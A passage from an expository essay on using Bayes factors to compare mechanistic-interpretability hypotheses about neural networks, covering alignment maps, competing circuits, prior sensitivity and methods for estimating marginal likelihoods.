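The algorithm-first strategy has a more serious problem when a researcher can freely choose how the network encodes the algorithm's variables. The researcher specifies the encoding with an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps the coordinates that stand for variables between inputs, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network.

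Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The theorem has some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
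- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Under these assumptions, the map can work like a lookup table that identifies each input from its activations and sends each swapped combination to activations that produce the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

They also trained such maps in practice. On the name-completion task, flexible non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, accuracy roughly followed the model's progress during training and came close to perfect only at the end. But in a smaller network that compares pairs of vectors, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps not being flexible enough.

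"This network implements algorithm A" is therefore a composite hypothesis, because it doesn't specify the map. If a researcher scores each algorithm by its best map, every one gets a perfect score, and the maximised likelihood ratio between any two is 1.

Averaging over maps could restore a distinction. Suppose each map makes a definite prediction for every intervention, so that its likelihood is either 1 or 0, and each intervention has two possible outcomes. The marginal likelihood of algorithm A is then the share of the prior weight on maps that have predicted every result so far:

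$$p(D\mid A) = \sum_{\phi} \pi(\phi\mid A)\,p(D\mid A,\phi) = \text{prior weight of the maps that still fit}$$

Lookup tables lose weight quickly under this formula. A table that is correct for familiar names is right about unfamiliar ones only by chance, so each result with new names rules out about half of the remaining tables. A simple map that captures how the network encodes the variable keeps all its weight. Suppose that for algorithm A, one millionth of the prior weight is on simple maps that work for all names and the rest is on lookup tables, while for algorithm B no simple map works. The Bayes factor for A over B is still about 1.001 after 10 prompts with new names, but it rises to about 2 after 20 prompts and about 1.1 million after 40.

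Sutter and colleagues have some evidence that this would work. Their learned maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on names that were not in the training data. A Bayes factor should therefore include results on new names, because flexible maps can pass a test on familiar ones.

The result also depends on the prior over maps. If the prior puts all its weight on lookup tables, each new result eliminates half of that weight under both algorithms, so the Bayes factor stays at 1. If the prior allows only linear maps, an algorithm whose variables the network stores non-linearly gets no support. A reasonable compromise is to give simple maps more weight without ruling out complicated ones. But unrestricted maps have no natural uniform distribution, so any such prior is an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance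 a map's accuracy against its complexity. Bayesian averaging does balance the two, but only after someone has chosen the prior.

The evidence for preferring linear maps is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model, although small networks had them. It also noted that neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps between brains and models are too permissive or too strict. *Parasite Features* (2026) showed that linear maps can also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features to imitate a variable. In one task, this made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations were less prone to such errors but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

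### Several mechanisms for one task, or several circuits for one mechanism

Researchers usually treat their hypotheses as mutually exclusive, assuming the network uses either mechanism A or mechanism B. But it might use A for some prompts and B for others.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that standard methods can return a single circuit when the model uses two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Circuits found on one task alone scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. The combined circuit was faithful to both tasks because it contained parts of both mechanisms.

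The same can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in grammar, complexity or subject matter, and checked 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. Just one of the two circuits transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In a Qwen model, one circuit scored 0.93 when the model had to recall the first object in a list, but 0.27 when it had to recall the eighth. Partial transfer could mean that two mechanisms overlap or that one includes the other, so the 7 pairs without any transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

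Suppose a network uses mechanism A on 60 prompts and mechanism B on 40, and each prompt favours the mechanism actually used by 3 nats. The log Bayes factor for "always A" against "always B" is 3 × (60 − 40) = 60 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for "always A" even though it is wrong about 40% of the prompts. The remedy is to add a third hypothesis, under which the network uses A on each prompt with some unknown probability and B otherwise. Averaged over all values of that probability, the mixed hypothesis beats "always A" by about 56 nats. To find candidates for such mixtures, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by the connections that matter for each and then searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since similar patterns of connections don't guarantee a shared mechanism.

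The opposite problem is that one mechanism can yield several circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that involves copying a sequence of tokens. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data, and got circuits that looked specialised for rare or common tokens. But the connections unique to one frequency range also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same frequency range also gave different circuits. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed differences below about one to three percentage points of accuracy.

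Listing such circuits as separate hypotheses distorts the prior odds. If 15 versions of one mechanism and one version of its rival get equal weight, the first mechanism starts with odds of 15 to 1 only because the search ran more often. Bayat Makou and colleagues' result also makes low overlap weaker evidence that circuits implement different mechanisms, including for the two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2.

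### Comparing classes of explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers should report all of them, as an equivalence class, rather than pick one. Preferring simpler explanations can shrink the class but may still leave more than one. In one of the paper's examples, the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other.

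Bayes factors handle such classes easily. Let a class $C$ contain explanations $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. If they all give the data the same probability, then

$$p(D\mid C) = \sum_i w_i\,p(D\mid h_i) = p(D\mid h_1)$$

The size of the class and the weights inside it don't affect the result. The 85 XOR circuits together have the same marginal likelihood as any one of them, and a researcher can compare the class with circuits that get some answers wrong. Grouping the circuits also removes the double counting, because the prior odds now apply to classes.

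How much this helps depends on what the members of the class have in common. In the copying task, the different circuits appear to do the same computation, so knowing the class is enough to know what the network computes. In the XOR network, the class includes two different algorithms, so we still don't know which one the network uses.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* groups networks by mechanism without first identifying the mechanism. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence, the researchers make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether one network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is near 1 for networks with the same mechanism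 and near 0 for networks with different ones.

They tried this on transformers they had built to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using six known procedures, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name-completion task, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. However, the method requires knowing which components don't matter, and for the name task the researchers took this from earlier circuit studies. If there is more than one valid circuit, there is also more than one set of components that they can safely alter.

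The score of 0.43 also shows that equivalence depends on the level of detail. Sorting in ascending order and sorting in descending order are different procedures, but for many purposes both are sorting. The researcher has to choose the level that fits the question before computing a Bayes factor between classes, and has to state which measurements define the classes. Subcircuits 34 and 44 belonged to the same class when the data were only the network's answers to the four inputs, but to different classes once the researchers swapped the rest of the network.

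## How much does the answer depend on the prior over unspecified details?

In the 20-prompt example, spreading the prior on the hit rate over 0 to 1 instead of 0.5 to 1 halved the Bayes factor. The prior's influence on a Bayes factor doesn't fade as data accumulate, which surprises people who are used to estimating effects, where a few hundred observations make most priors irrelevant.

### One effect, two priors

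Suppose a researcher removes a head on 100 independent prompts, and the logit difference falls by 0.25 on average. The fall varies between prompts with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1, so the standard error is 0.1 and the effect is $z = 2.5$ standard errors from zero. Hypothesis $H_0$ is that removing the head has no average effect. $H_1$ leaves the average effect open, with a normal prior centred on zero whose standard deviation is $\tau$. Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals*, give the Bayes factor for this case, which in the present notation is

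$$B_{01} = \sqrt{1+r}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{r}{1+r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If $\tau$ is 1 logit, $r$ is 100 and $B_{01}$ is 10.05 × 0.0453 = 0.46, so the data favour an effect by 2.2 to 1. If $\tau$ is 10 logits, $r$ is 10,000. The square-root factor grows from 10.05 to 100 while the exponential factor hardly changes, so the data favour no effect by 4.4 to 1.

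The estimated effect under $H_1$ is almost the same in both cases, 0.248 and 0.250. An estimate depends on the shape of the prior near the data, and both priors are nearly flat there. The Bayes factor also depends on the prior's height near the data. The wider prior is a tenth as high near 0.25 because it spreads its weight over effects of 10 or 20 logits, which the data rule out.

For large $r$, the log Bayes factor in favour of an effect is approximately

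$$\ln B_{10} \approx \frac{z^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\ln n - \ln\frac{\tau}{\sigma}$$

The last term doesn't contain $n$, so more data cannot shrink it. If the average fall is still 0.25 after 1,000 prompts, the log Bayes factor is 27.8 nats with the narrower prior and 25.5 with the wider one. Both are overwhelming evidence for an effect, but the gap is still 2.3 nats, as it was with 100 prompts.

That gap is for one unspecified detail. The name circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, and a hypothesis could leave the effect of each one unspecified. Making all 26 priors ten times wider could lower that hypothesis's log Bayes factor by up to 60 nats against a rival with no unspecified effects. The earlier comparison of two circuits gave a total log Bayes factor of only 25 nats.

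### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

A standard significance test uses no prior. For an estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero, the p-value is 0.012, so the test rejects "no effect", while a Bayes factor with a wide enough prior supports "no effect". Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) distinguishes two versions.

In one version, the sample grows while $z$ stays fixed. With $z = 1.96$, even prior odds and a prior on the effect as wide as the noise, "no effect" has a posterior probability of 95% after 16,818 observations, although a significance test rejects it at the 5% level. Robert objects that $z$ would not stay fixed in practice. If the effect is real, $z$ grows with the sample, and both the test and the Bayes factor detect the effect.

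In the other version, the data stay fixed while the prior widens. Robert sees nothing paradoxical in this either, since a prior that spreads out without limit puts almost no weight on effects close to the data. But this version is a problem for mechanism hypotheses, because "this head matters" doesn't specify how wide the prior should be.

Large samples also expose a problem with $H_0$. Removing almost any head changes the output slightly, so an average effect of exactly zero is nearly always false. With a million prompts, an effect of 0.01 logits would be 10 standard errors from zero, and the Bayes factor would favour an effect by 43 nats even though the head contributes almost nothing. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) mentions replacing the exact value with an interval. An exact zero can still approximate a prior concentrated tightly around zero, which is how *The Jeffreys-Lindley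 Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) treats it. If a researcher defined "no effect" for a network as less than 0.05 logits, the approximation would fail once the standard error fell below 0.05 logits.

### Why "no preference" leaves the factor undefined

One way to avoid choosing $\tau$ might be to give every possible effect the same weight $c$, from minus infinity to infinity. The total weight is then infinite, so this is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call such a prior improper. It works well for estimation because $c$ cancels. In the Bayes factor it remains:

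$$B_{10} = c\,\sqrt{2\pi}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\;e^{z^2/2}$$

For the head above, the Bayes factor is $5.7c$, so setting $c$ to 1 gives odds of 5.7 to 1 for an effect. If the researcher measures the same effect in thousandths of a logit and again sets $c$ to 1, the odds become 5,700 to 1. Since nothing determines $c$, the Bayes factor is undefined.

The problem is less serious for details that both hypotheses share. Betancourt, Clare and Pericchi (2026), in *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors*, discuss a test of the variance of measurements whose mean is also unknown. Both hypotheses leave the mean open, and there are good arguments that the arbitrary constants in its prior cancel. For the same reason, the vague prior on the error variance was harmless in the comparison of two circuits. A detail that only one hypothesis leaves open needs a prior with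 a total weight of 1.

### Priors from random weights

For a comparison of learned solutions, there is a natural candidate. Developers start training from random weights, drawn from a distribution they have chosen. A solution's prior weight could be the probability that a network drawn from this distribution already implements it:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\theta \text{ implements } f]\;p_{\text{init}}(\theta)\,d\theta$$

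Here $\theta$ is a full set of weights, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they implement solution $f$ and 0 otherwise. The prior probability of $f$ is roughly the volume it occupies in weight space. Using this prior to describe what real networks learn assumes that, among solutions that fit the data, training finds each one in proportion to its volume.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, finds each solution about as often as Bayesian sampling does. Their networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and two networks counted as the same solution if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ solutions. They compared a million networks trained by SGD with a million Bayesian samples. The 913 solutions that appeared in both sets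 made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A solution's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. However, the Bayesian samples came from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Later work found larger discrepancies. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They estimated how many of the weight settings that fit the training images reach each level of test accuracy. With 30 training images of digits, a typical network that fit them had 28.5% test accuracy in the smallest architecture, compared with 58.7% after gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. So the volume prior describes the results of training poorly with little training data and better with more.

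How much the prior matters also depends on the architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. They proved that randomly drawn weights that fit the data generalise worse as the network gets wider, until they are no better than chance. In linear networks with normalised weights, randomly drawn weights that fit the data generalise better as the network gets deeper, until they generalise perfectly. In their experiments, gradient descent continued to generalise well as width or depth increased.

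A researcher could try to correct the prior for such differences. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates which penalty, added to the loss, would explain the weights that training reaches. A penalty $R(\theta)$ on the total loss corresponds to a prior proportional to $e^{-R(\theta)}$, so the researcher could turn the estimated penalty into a prior. But the researcher has to propose the penalty's form, similar penalties are hard to tell apart, and Rudoler and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't prove the estimate is right.

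### Measuring the volume of a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the volume around one trained network. They start from its weights, pick a random direction, and search for the distance at which the network's outputs differ from the original by more than a set amount, usually a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They then combine the distances for many directions into a volume weighted by the initialisation distribution. In a network with millions of weights, a few unusually flat directions account for nearly all of the volume, and random sampling misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use gradient information from training to sample flatter directions more often.

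Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing the trained network at random is 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for Pythia 31M, a small language model. That is about 830 million nats, so an error of one part in a million in the logarithm would change a log Bayes factor by 830 nats. Some of the error may cancel when two networks are compared, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are. Their comparisons do at least go in the expected direction. For example, they estimate a lower probability for an image classifier trained to do badly on held-out images than for a normally trained one.

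The volume around one network is also only part of a solution's prior probability, since many other parameter settings can implement the same solution. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found cases in modular arithmetic where training reached a region with less volume than an available alternative. They suggest that many small regions of the same kind may together have more volume than the alternative.

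The answer also depends on how the network is parameterised. Fan and colleagues point out that multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Each solution therefore has infinitely many rescaled copies, and its volume can be infinite if all weight settings count equally. Weighting the settings by the initialisation distribution makes the total finite, but it counts some copies more than others, and a different initialisation would give a different prior.

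Mingard and colleagues grouped networks by their outputs, but two different mechanisms can give identical outputs. A prior over mechanisms therefore also requires a test of whether a given set of weights implements each mechanism, which brings back the problem of telling mechanisms apart.

### Priors from simplicity

A simplicity prior gives lower probability to solutions that take longer to describe. If a description needs $L$ bits, the probability is proportional to $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit lowers the log probability by 0.69 nats. Scherlis and Belrose relate this to volume by interpreting its negative logarithm as the length of a description of the network. For Pythia 31M, that length is nearly 40 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. The method tends to underestimate volume, which may explain part of the excess, and training may also have moved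 the weights far from their usual starting values.

The main weakness of description length is that it depends on the language used to describe the hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis is that a circuit in GPT-2 small consists of 5 heads, and another is that it consists of 8, with one connection between each pair of heads. Neither specifies which heads. The circuits then have 10 and 28 connections. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Méloux and colleagues counted 32,491 possible connections. A code that lists the connections needs 134 more nats for the larger circuit, while a code that lists the heads and connects every pair by default needs only 9 more. Both codes are reasonable, and the choice between them changes the log Bayes factor by 125 nats.

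This penalty is part of the Bayes factor because the hypotheses don't specify which heads take part. If a researcher compares two circuits whose components are all specified, any preference for the smaller one belongs in the prior odds.

Circuit size is a popular measure of simplicity with some theoretical support. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a post about a talk on learning theory, reports that Bayesian learning with neural networks favours functions that small circuits of logic gates can compute, under certain scalings of the weight prior. Gradient descent may not have this bias. Checking whether an odd number of 1,000 inputs are 1 takes only about 2,000 gates, but according to the discussion below the post, Bayesian learning can find this function and gradient descent cannot. Circuit size would therefore be a poor guide to what training produces in this case.

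A prior that favors short programs can also mislead. Copying a binary number from input to output takes a very short program, but an ordinary fully connected network trained only on odd numbers doesn't learn to copy even ones reliably. Researchers can check a simplicity prior against what networks learn, as some have done by fitting a compression-based prior to transformers. Similar priors exist for probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations.

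### Priors from expert judgement

When we compare explanations, the unspecified details are often effect sizes, and experts may know which sizes are plausible. Pawel and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of dexamethasone for Covid-19. The trial's steering committee had planned the sample size around a 20% reduction in the risk of death, so Pawel and colleagues centred one prior on that reduction. They chose the spread of another prior so that 90% of its weight lies between half and double the risk.

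The name task in GPT-2 small also has a natural scale, because the whole logit difference averages 3.56. If the prior on one head's effect has a standard deviation of 1 logit, an effect two standard deviations from zero is about half of that difference. If the standard deviation is 10, an effect only one standard deviation from zero is nearly three times the whole difference. The first prior is much more sensible, so 2.2 to 1 for an effect is a better summary of the 100 prompts than 4.4 to 1 against.

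Experts can be wrong about networks. Under a prior concentrated on large effects, the 5% fall after removing the three Name Mover Heads would have been evidence against copying, although the heads do copy. Measured effects of heads in other circuits would be a better basis for the prior, as long as the researcher includes heads with negligible effects and has reason to think the new head is comparable.

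### Reporting a range

When several priors are defensible, the simplest remedy is to report the Bayes factor for all of them. For the head with an effect of 2.5 standard errors, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the prior (logits) | Odds for an effect |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 0.23 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2.3 | about even |
| 10 | 1 to 4.4 |

For every prior width between 0.1 and 1 logit, the data favour an effect by at most 5.5 to 1. They favour no effect only when the width exceeds 2.3 logits, which is wider than most people would defend for a single head. The evidence for an effect is therefore weak, but its direction is fairly robust to the choice of prior width.

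The same approach works for two circuits if the researcher varies the priors on shared details together. Varying them separately would exaggerate the uncertainty, since it is hard to justify a wide error variance for one circuit and a narrow one for the other. With many unshared details, such as 26 separate head effects, the range of Bayes factors can be very large.

A researcher can also look for the prior that makes the evidence against $H_0$ as strong as possible. Pawel and colleagues give three such bounds, written here as the largest possible factor for an effect:

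$$\text{any prior: } e^{z^2/2} \qquad \text{normal priors centred on zero: } \frac{e^{(z^2-1)/2}}{|z|} \qquad \text{p-value bound: } \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}$$

The second formula holds when $|z| > 1$. The third holds when $p$ is below about 0.37, and it assumes a particular family of distributions for the p-value when there is an effect. For the example, the three formulas give 22.8, 5.5 and 6.7. The first formula puts all the prior weight on the observed effect, so it is the same maximised ratio that overstated the evidence in the coin-toss example. Pawel and colleagues regard it as blatantly biased.

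These bounds are useful for dismissing weak claims. For example, an effect of 2.5 standard errors cannot be strong evidence under any normal prior centred on zero. But the bounds can never favour $H_0$, so they cannot support a claim that a head plays no part. They are also less useful for comparing two rival circuits with unspecified details, because the researcher has to pair the most favourable prior for each circuit with the least favourable prior for the other. Unless the class of priors is narrow, the resulting range of Bayes factors will usually include 1.

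### Using some of the data to set the prior

Another approach uses a small part of the data to turn an improper prior into a proper one, then computes the Bayes factor from the rest. The improper prior's arbitrary constant cancels, but as *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* points out, the answer depends on which observations the researcher uses to make the prior proper.

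The fractional Bayes factor, which Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 1995, avoids choosing particular observations by raising the whole likelihood to a small power $b$:

$$B_{12}^{(b)} = \frac{q_1}{q_2}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\int p(D\mid\theta_i)\,\pi(\theta_i)\,d\theta_i}{\int p(D\mid\theta_i)^{b}\,\pi(\theta_i)\,d\theta_i}$$

The constant appears in both integrals of $q_i$ and cancels. According to *Objective Bayes Covariate-Adjusted Sparse Graphical Model Selection* (2015), O'Hagan's default for $b$ is the smallest usable number of observations divided by the total. For the head with 100 prompts, that is 0.01, and the factor is

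$$B_{10}^{(b)} = \sqrt b\;e^{(1-b)z^2/2} = 2.2$$

With $b = 0.1$ it would be 5.3. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) quotes O'Hagan conceding that the method may seem only to replace one arbitrary choice with another.

The intrinsic Bayes factor uses real subsets of the data. Let $B^N$ be the factor computed with improper priors, and $D_\ell$ a minimal training sample, meaning the smallest subset that makes the priors proper. Averaging over all $L$ such subsets gives

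$$B_{10}^{I} = B_{10}^{N}(D)\times\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} B_{01}^{N}(D_\ell)$$

In the example, one prompt is enough for a training sample. If the prompts scatter as the error model assumes, the factor is about 1.6. The geometric mean gives 1.3 instead. Betancourt and colleagues avoid choosing an average by using the training sample most favourable to an effect, which gives an upper bound of $e^{z^2/2}/\sqrt n$, or 2.3. For fixed $z$, this bound falls as the sample grows, unlike the bounds from Pawel and colleagues, so it can favour $H_0$.

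*Generalization of Jeffreys' divergence based priors for Bayesian hypothesis testing* (2008) explains that, for large samples, both methods correspond to ordinary priors, so neither really avoids using one. The intrinsic Bayes factor of 1.6 matches the one from a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.4 logits. The method takes this standard deviation from the scatter between prompts, which may be unrelated to how large a head's effect could plausibly be.

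These methods are still reasonable defaults for effect sizes in a circuit comparison, since two research groups with the same data and settings would get the same number. The training samples should consist of whole templates, not single prompts. With ten templates, $b$ would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the standard error would also have to be calculated from the differences between templates.

The methods help much less with alignment maps. A small training sample can't determine a map that works like a lookup table, because results for ten names leave its entries for all other names unspecified. The researcher still has to choose a prior, and should show how the Bayes factor changes when simple maps get more or less prior weight.

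## How can the marginal likelihood be calculated or approximated?

Choosing an error model and a parameter prior determines the marginal likelihood, but it still has to be computed. The 20-prompt example has an exact answer, 0.048, so it is a convenient test for methods designed for harder problems.

Estimates of the marginal likelihood rarely have to be precise. A 10% error changes the log Bayes factor by about 0.1 nats, whereas making one prior ten times wider changed it by 2.3 nats. But in large problems, some methods are wrong by tens or hundreds of nats, with no sign of the error in their output.

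### Exact answers and enumeration

The marginal likelihood has an exact formula for some combinations of likelihood and prior, such as counts with an evenly spread prior on the rate, or normal errors with a normal prior. Both removed-head examples could therefore use formulas. For other combinations, if there are only one or two open details, a researcher can evaluate the likelihood times the prior on a grid of, say, 100 points per detail and add up the results. The grid quickly becomes too large as details are added. With a separate effect for each of the 26 heads in the name circuit, it would have $10^{52}$ points.

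If the open details are discrete, the integral is a sum, which can be computed exactly when there are few enough candidates. The task with hidden circuits of logic gates had at most 3,924. The hypothesis "this circuit consists of 5 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small" covers 481 million circuits, which would take about six days to evaluate at a millisecond each. With 26 heads, there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ circuits, which is too many to enumerate.

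### Averaging over random draws

The simplest general method follows the definition. Draw many settings of the open details from the prior, compute the likelihood of the data under each, and take the average:

$$\hat p(D\mid H) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p(D\mid\theta_i,H), \qquad \theta_i \sim \pi(\theta\mid H)$$

In the 20-prompt example, 1,000 draws typically give an answer within about 4% of the truth. But if a hypothesis has 26 unknown rates, the data show 14 hits in 20 for each, and we draw all the rates together, it takes about $10^{12}$ draws to reduce the typical error to the size of the answer itself. With fewer draws, the sample nearly always misses the small region where the likelihood is high, and the estimate is far too low. If the rates were independent, we could split the problem into 26 easy integrals, but we can't do this when the heads affect one another.

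It seems better to draw from the posterior distribution, which is the prior reweighted by the likelihood and so concentrates on settings that fit the data. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this by moving through the possible settings in small random steps, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging the likelihood over these draws would give the wrong answer, because the draws already favour good fits. The harmonic mean estimator averages the reciprocal of the likelihood instead, since

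$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(D\mid\theta,H)}\right] = \frac{1}{p(D\mid H)}$$

The identity is correct, and the estimator takes almost no extra computation once an MCMC run exists. But its variance can be infinite, and is infinite even in the 20-prompt example. Rates below 0.3 contribute 30% of the average on the left, because the likelihood there is tiny and its reciprocal is enormous, but only about one posterior draw in 9,000 falls in that range. A run of 1,000 draws will usually contain none, which alone raises the estimate from 0.048 to about 0.068.

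Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, call the harmonic mean a good approximation for models with few parameters. The example has only one parameter, so having few parameters does not make the estimator reliable. The statistician Radford Neal called it "the worst estimator ever", and *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* repeats his judgment.

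Importance sampling takes its draws from a proposal distribution $q$ that the researcher chooses, and corrects for the choice by weighting each draw:

$$\hat p(D\mid H) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{p(D\mid\theta_i,H)\,\pi(\theta_i\mid H)}{q(\theta_i)}, \qquad \theta_i\sim q$$

The ideal proposal is the posterior itself, because every draw would give exactly the right answer, but computing its density requires the marginal likelihood. A reasonable guess at the posterior still helps a lot. In the 20-prompt example, a bell-shaped proposal with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13 needs about one fourteenth as many draws as the prior for the same accuracy. The method fails when the proposal gives too little probability to settings that the posterior allows, because a rare draw from those settings gets a huge weight, as with the harmonic mean.

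Bridge sampling is safer because it uses draws from both the proposal and the posterior:

$$p(D\mid H) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[p(D\mid\theta,H)\,\pi(\theta\mid H)\,\alpha(\theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}\big[q(\theta)\,\alpha(\theta)\big]}$$

The function $\alpha$ can be almost anything that is non-zero where the two distributions overlap. The most accurate choice depends on the unknown marginal likelihood, so the researcher starts with a rough estimate, uses it to compute $\alpha$, gets a better estimate and repeats until the estimate converges. Bridge sampling requires one MCMC run plus the extra draws from $q$. If the MCMC run has missed a region of good settings, bridge sampling will miss it too.

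### Moving from the prior to the posterior in steps

When no simple proposal resembles the posterior, a researcher can build a series of distributions between the prior and the posterior. Raising the likelihood to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1 weakens the influence of the data:

$$p_\beta(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta\mid H)\,p(D\mid\theta,H)^\beta$$

Stepping-stone sampling uses a series of distributions proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to a power $\beta$, running from the prior at $\beta=0$ to the posterior at $\beta=1$. It uses importance sampling to estimate the ratio of normalising constants between each value of $\beta$ and the next, then multiplies these ratios to estimate the marginal likelihood. Neighbouring distributions are similar, so each ratio is easy to estimate even when the prior and posterior are very different.

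Thermodynamic integration uses the same series but averages the log likelihood at each value:

$$\ln p(D\mid H) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\ln p(D\mid\theta,H)\big]\,d\beta$$

In the 20-prompt example, the average log likelihood rises from −9.4 under the prior to −2.1 under the posterior, and the area under the curve is −3.04, the logarithm of 0.048. Most of the rise happens close to $\beta=0$, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how the $\beta$ values are spaced. Straight lines between values at 0, 0.5 and 1 give an estimate of 0.016, and adding a value at 0.1 improves it to 0.037. The usual advice is therefore to put more of the steps near the prior.

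Annealed importance sampling starts many draws from the prior and moves each one along the series. At every increase in $\beta$, the researcher multiplies the draw's weight by its likelihood raised to the power of the increase, then updates the draw with an MCMC step targeting the new distribution. The average final weight estimates the marginal likelihood. Sequential Monte Carlo adds a resampling step. When a few draws carry most of the weight, the algorithm copies them and drops the others.

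These methods require one MCMC run per value of $\beta$, or the equivalent computation, and can handle dozens or hundreds of open details if the likelihood is fast to compute. Penny and colleagues cite a comparison on biochemical networks in which annealed importance sampling offered the best balance of accuracy and computing time among the sampling methods. The draws can get stuck, however. If either of two heads could explain an effect, the posterior has two separate peaks, and a run with too few steps may find only one.

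Nested sampling takes another route, turning the integral over many details into a one-dimensional sum over likelihood levels:

1. Draw $N$ settings from the prior.
2. Record the lowest likelihood among them and remove that setting.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior, accepting only settings with a higher likelihood than the one removed.
4. Repeat until the remaining settings can add almost nothing to the total.

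Each removal multiplies the remaining share of the prior by about $e^{-1/N}$, so after $i$ removals the share is roughly $e^{-i/N}$. The marginal likelihood is the sum of the recorded likelihoods, each multiplied by the share of the prior lost at that step. If the settings that fit well occupy only $e^{-1000}$ of the prior, reaching them with 100 settings takes about 100,000 removals. The third step is the hard part. Drawing from the whole prior and rejecting draws below the threshold works at first, but the acceptance rate equals the remaining share, so later draws need an MCMC method, which can get stuck.

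### Laplace's method and BIC

Sampling is unnecessary if the posterior is close to a bell curve. Laplace's method finds the best-fitting setting $\hat\theta$, measures how sharply the posterior falls away from it in each direction, and computes the volume under the matching normal curve. For $d$ open details,

$$p(D\mid H) \approx p(D\mid\hat\theta,H)\;\pi(\hat\theta\mid H)\;(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}$$

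where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of that normal curve. In the 20-prompt example the best-fit likelihood is 0.192, the prior density is 1 and the curve's standard deviation is 0.102, which gives 0.049 against the exact 0.048. With the prior restricted to rates above 0.5, Laplace's method gives 0.098 and the exact value is 0.092, because part of the normal curve extends below 0.5, where the prior is zero.

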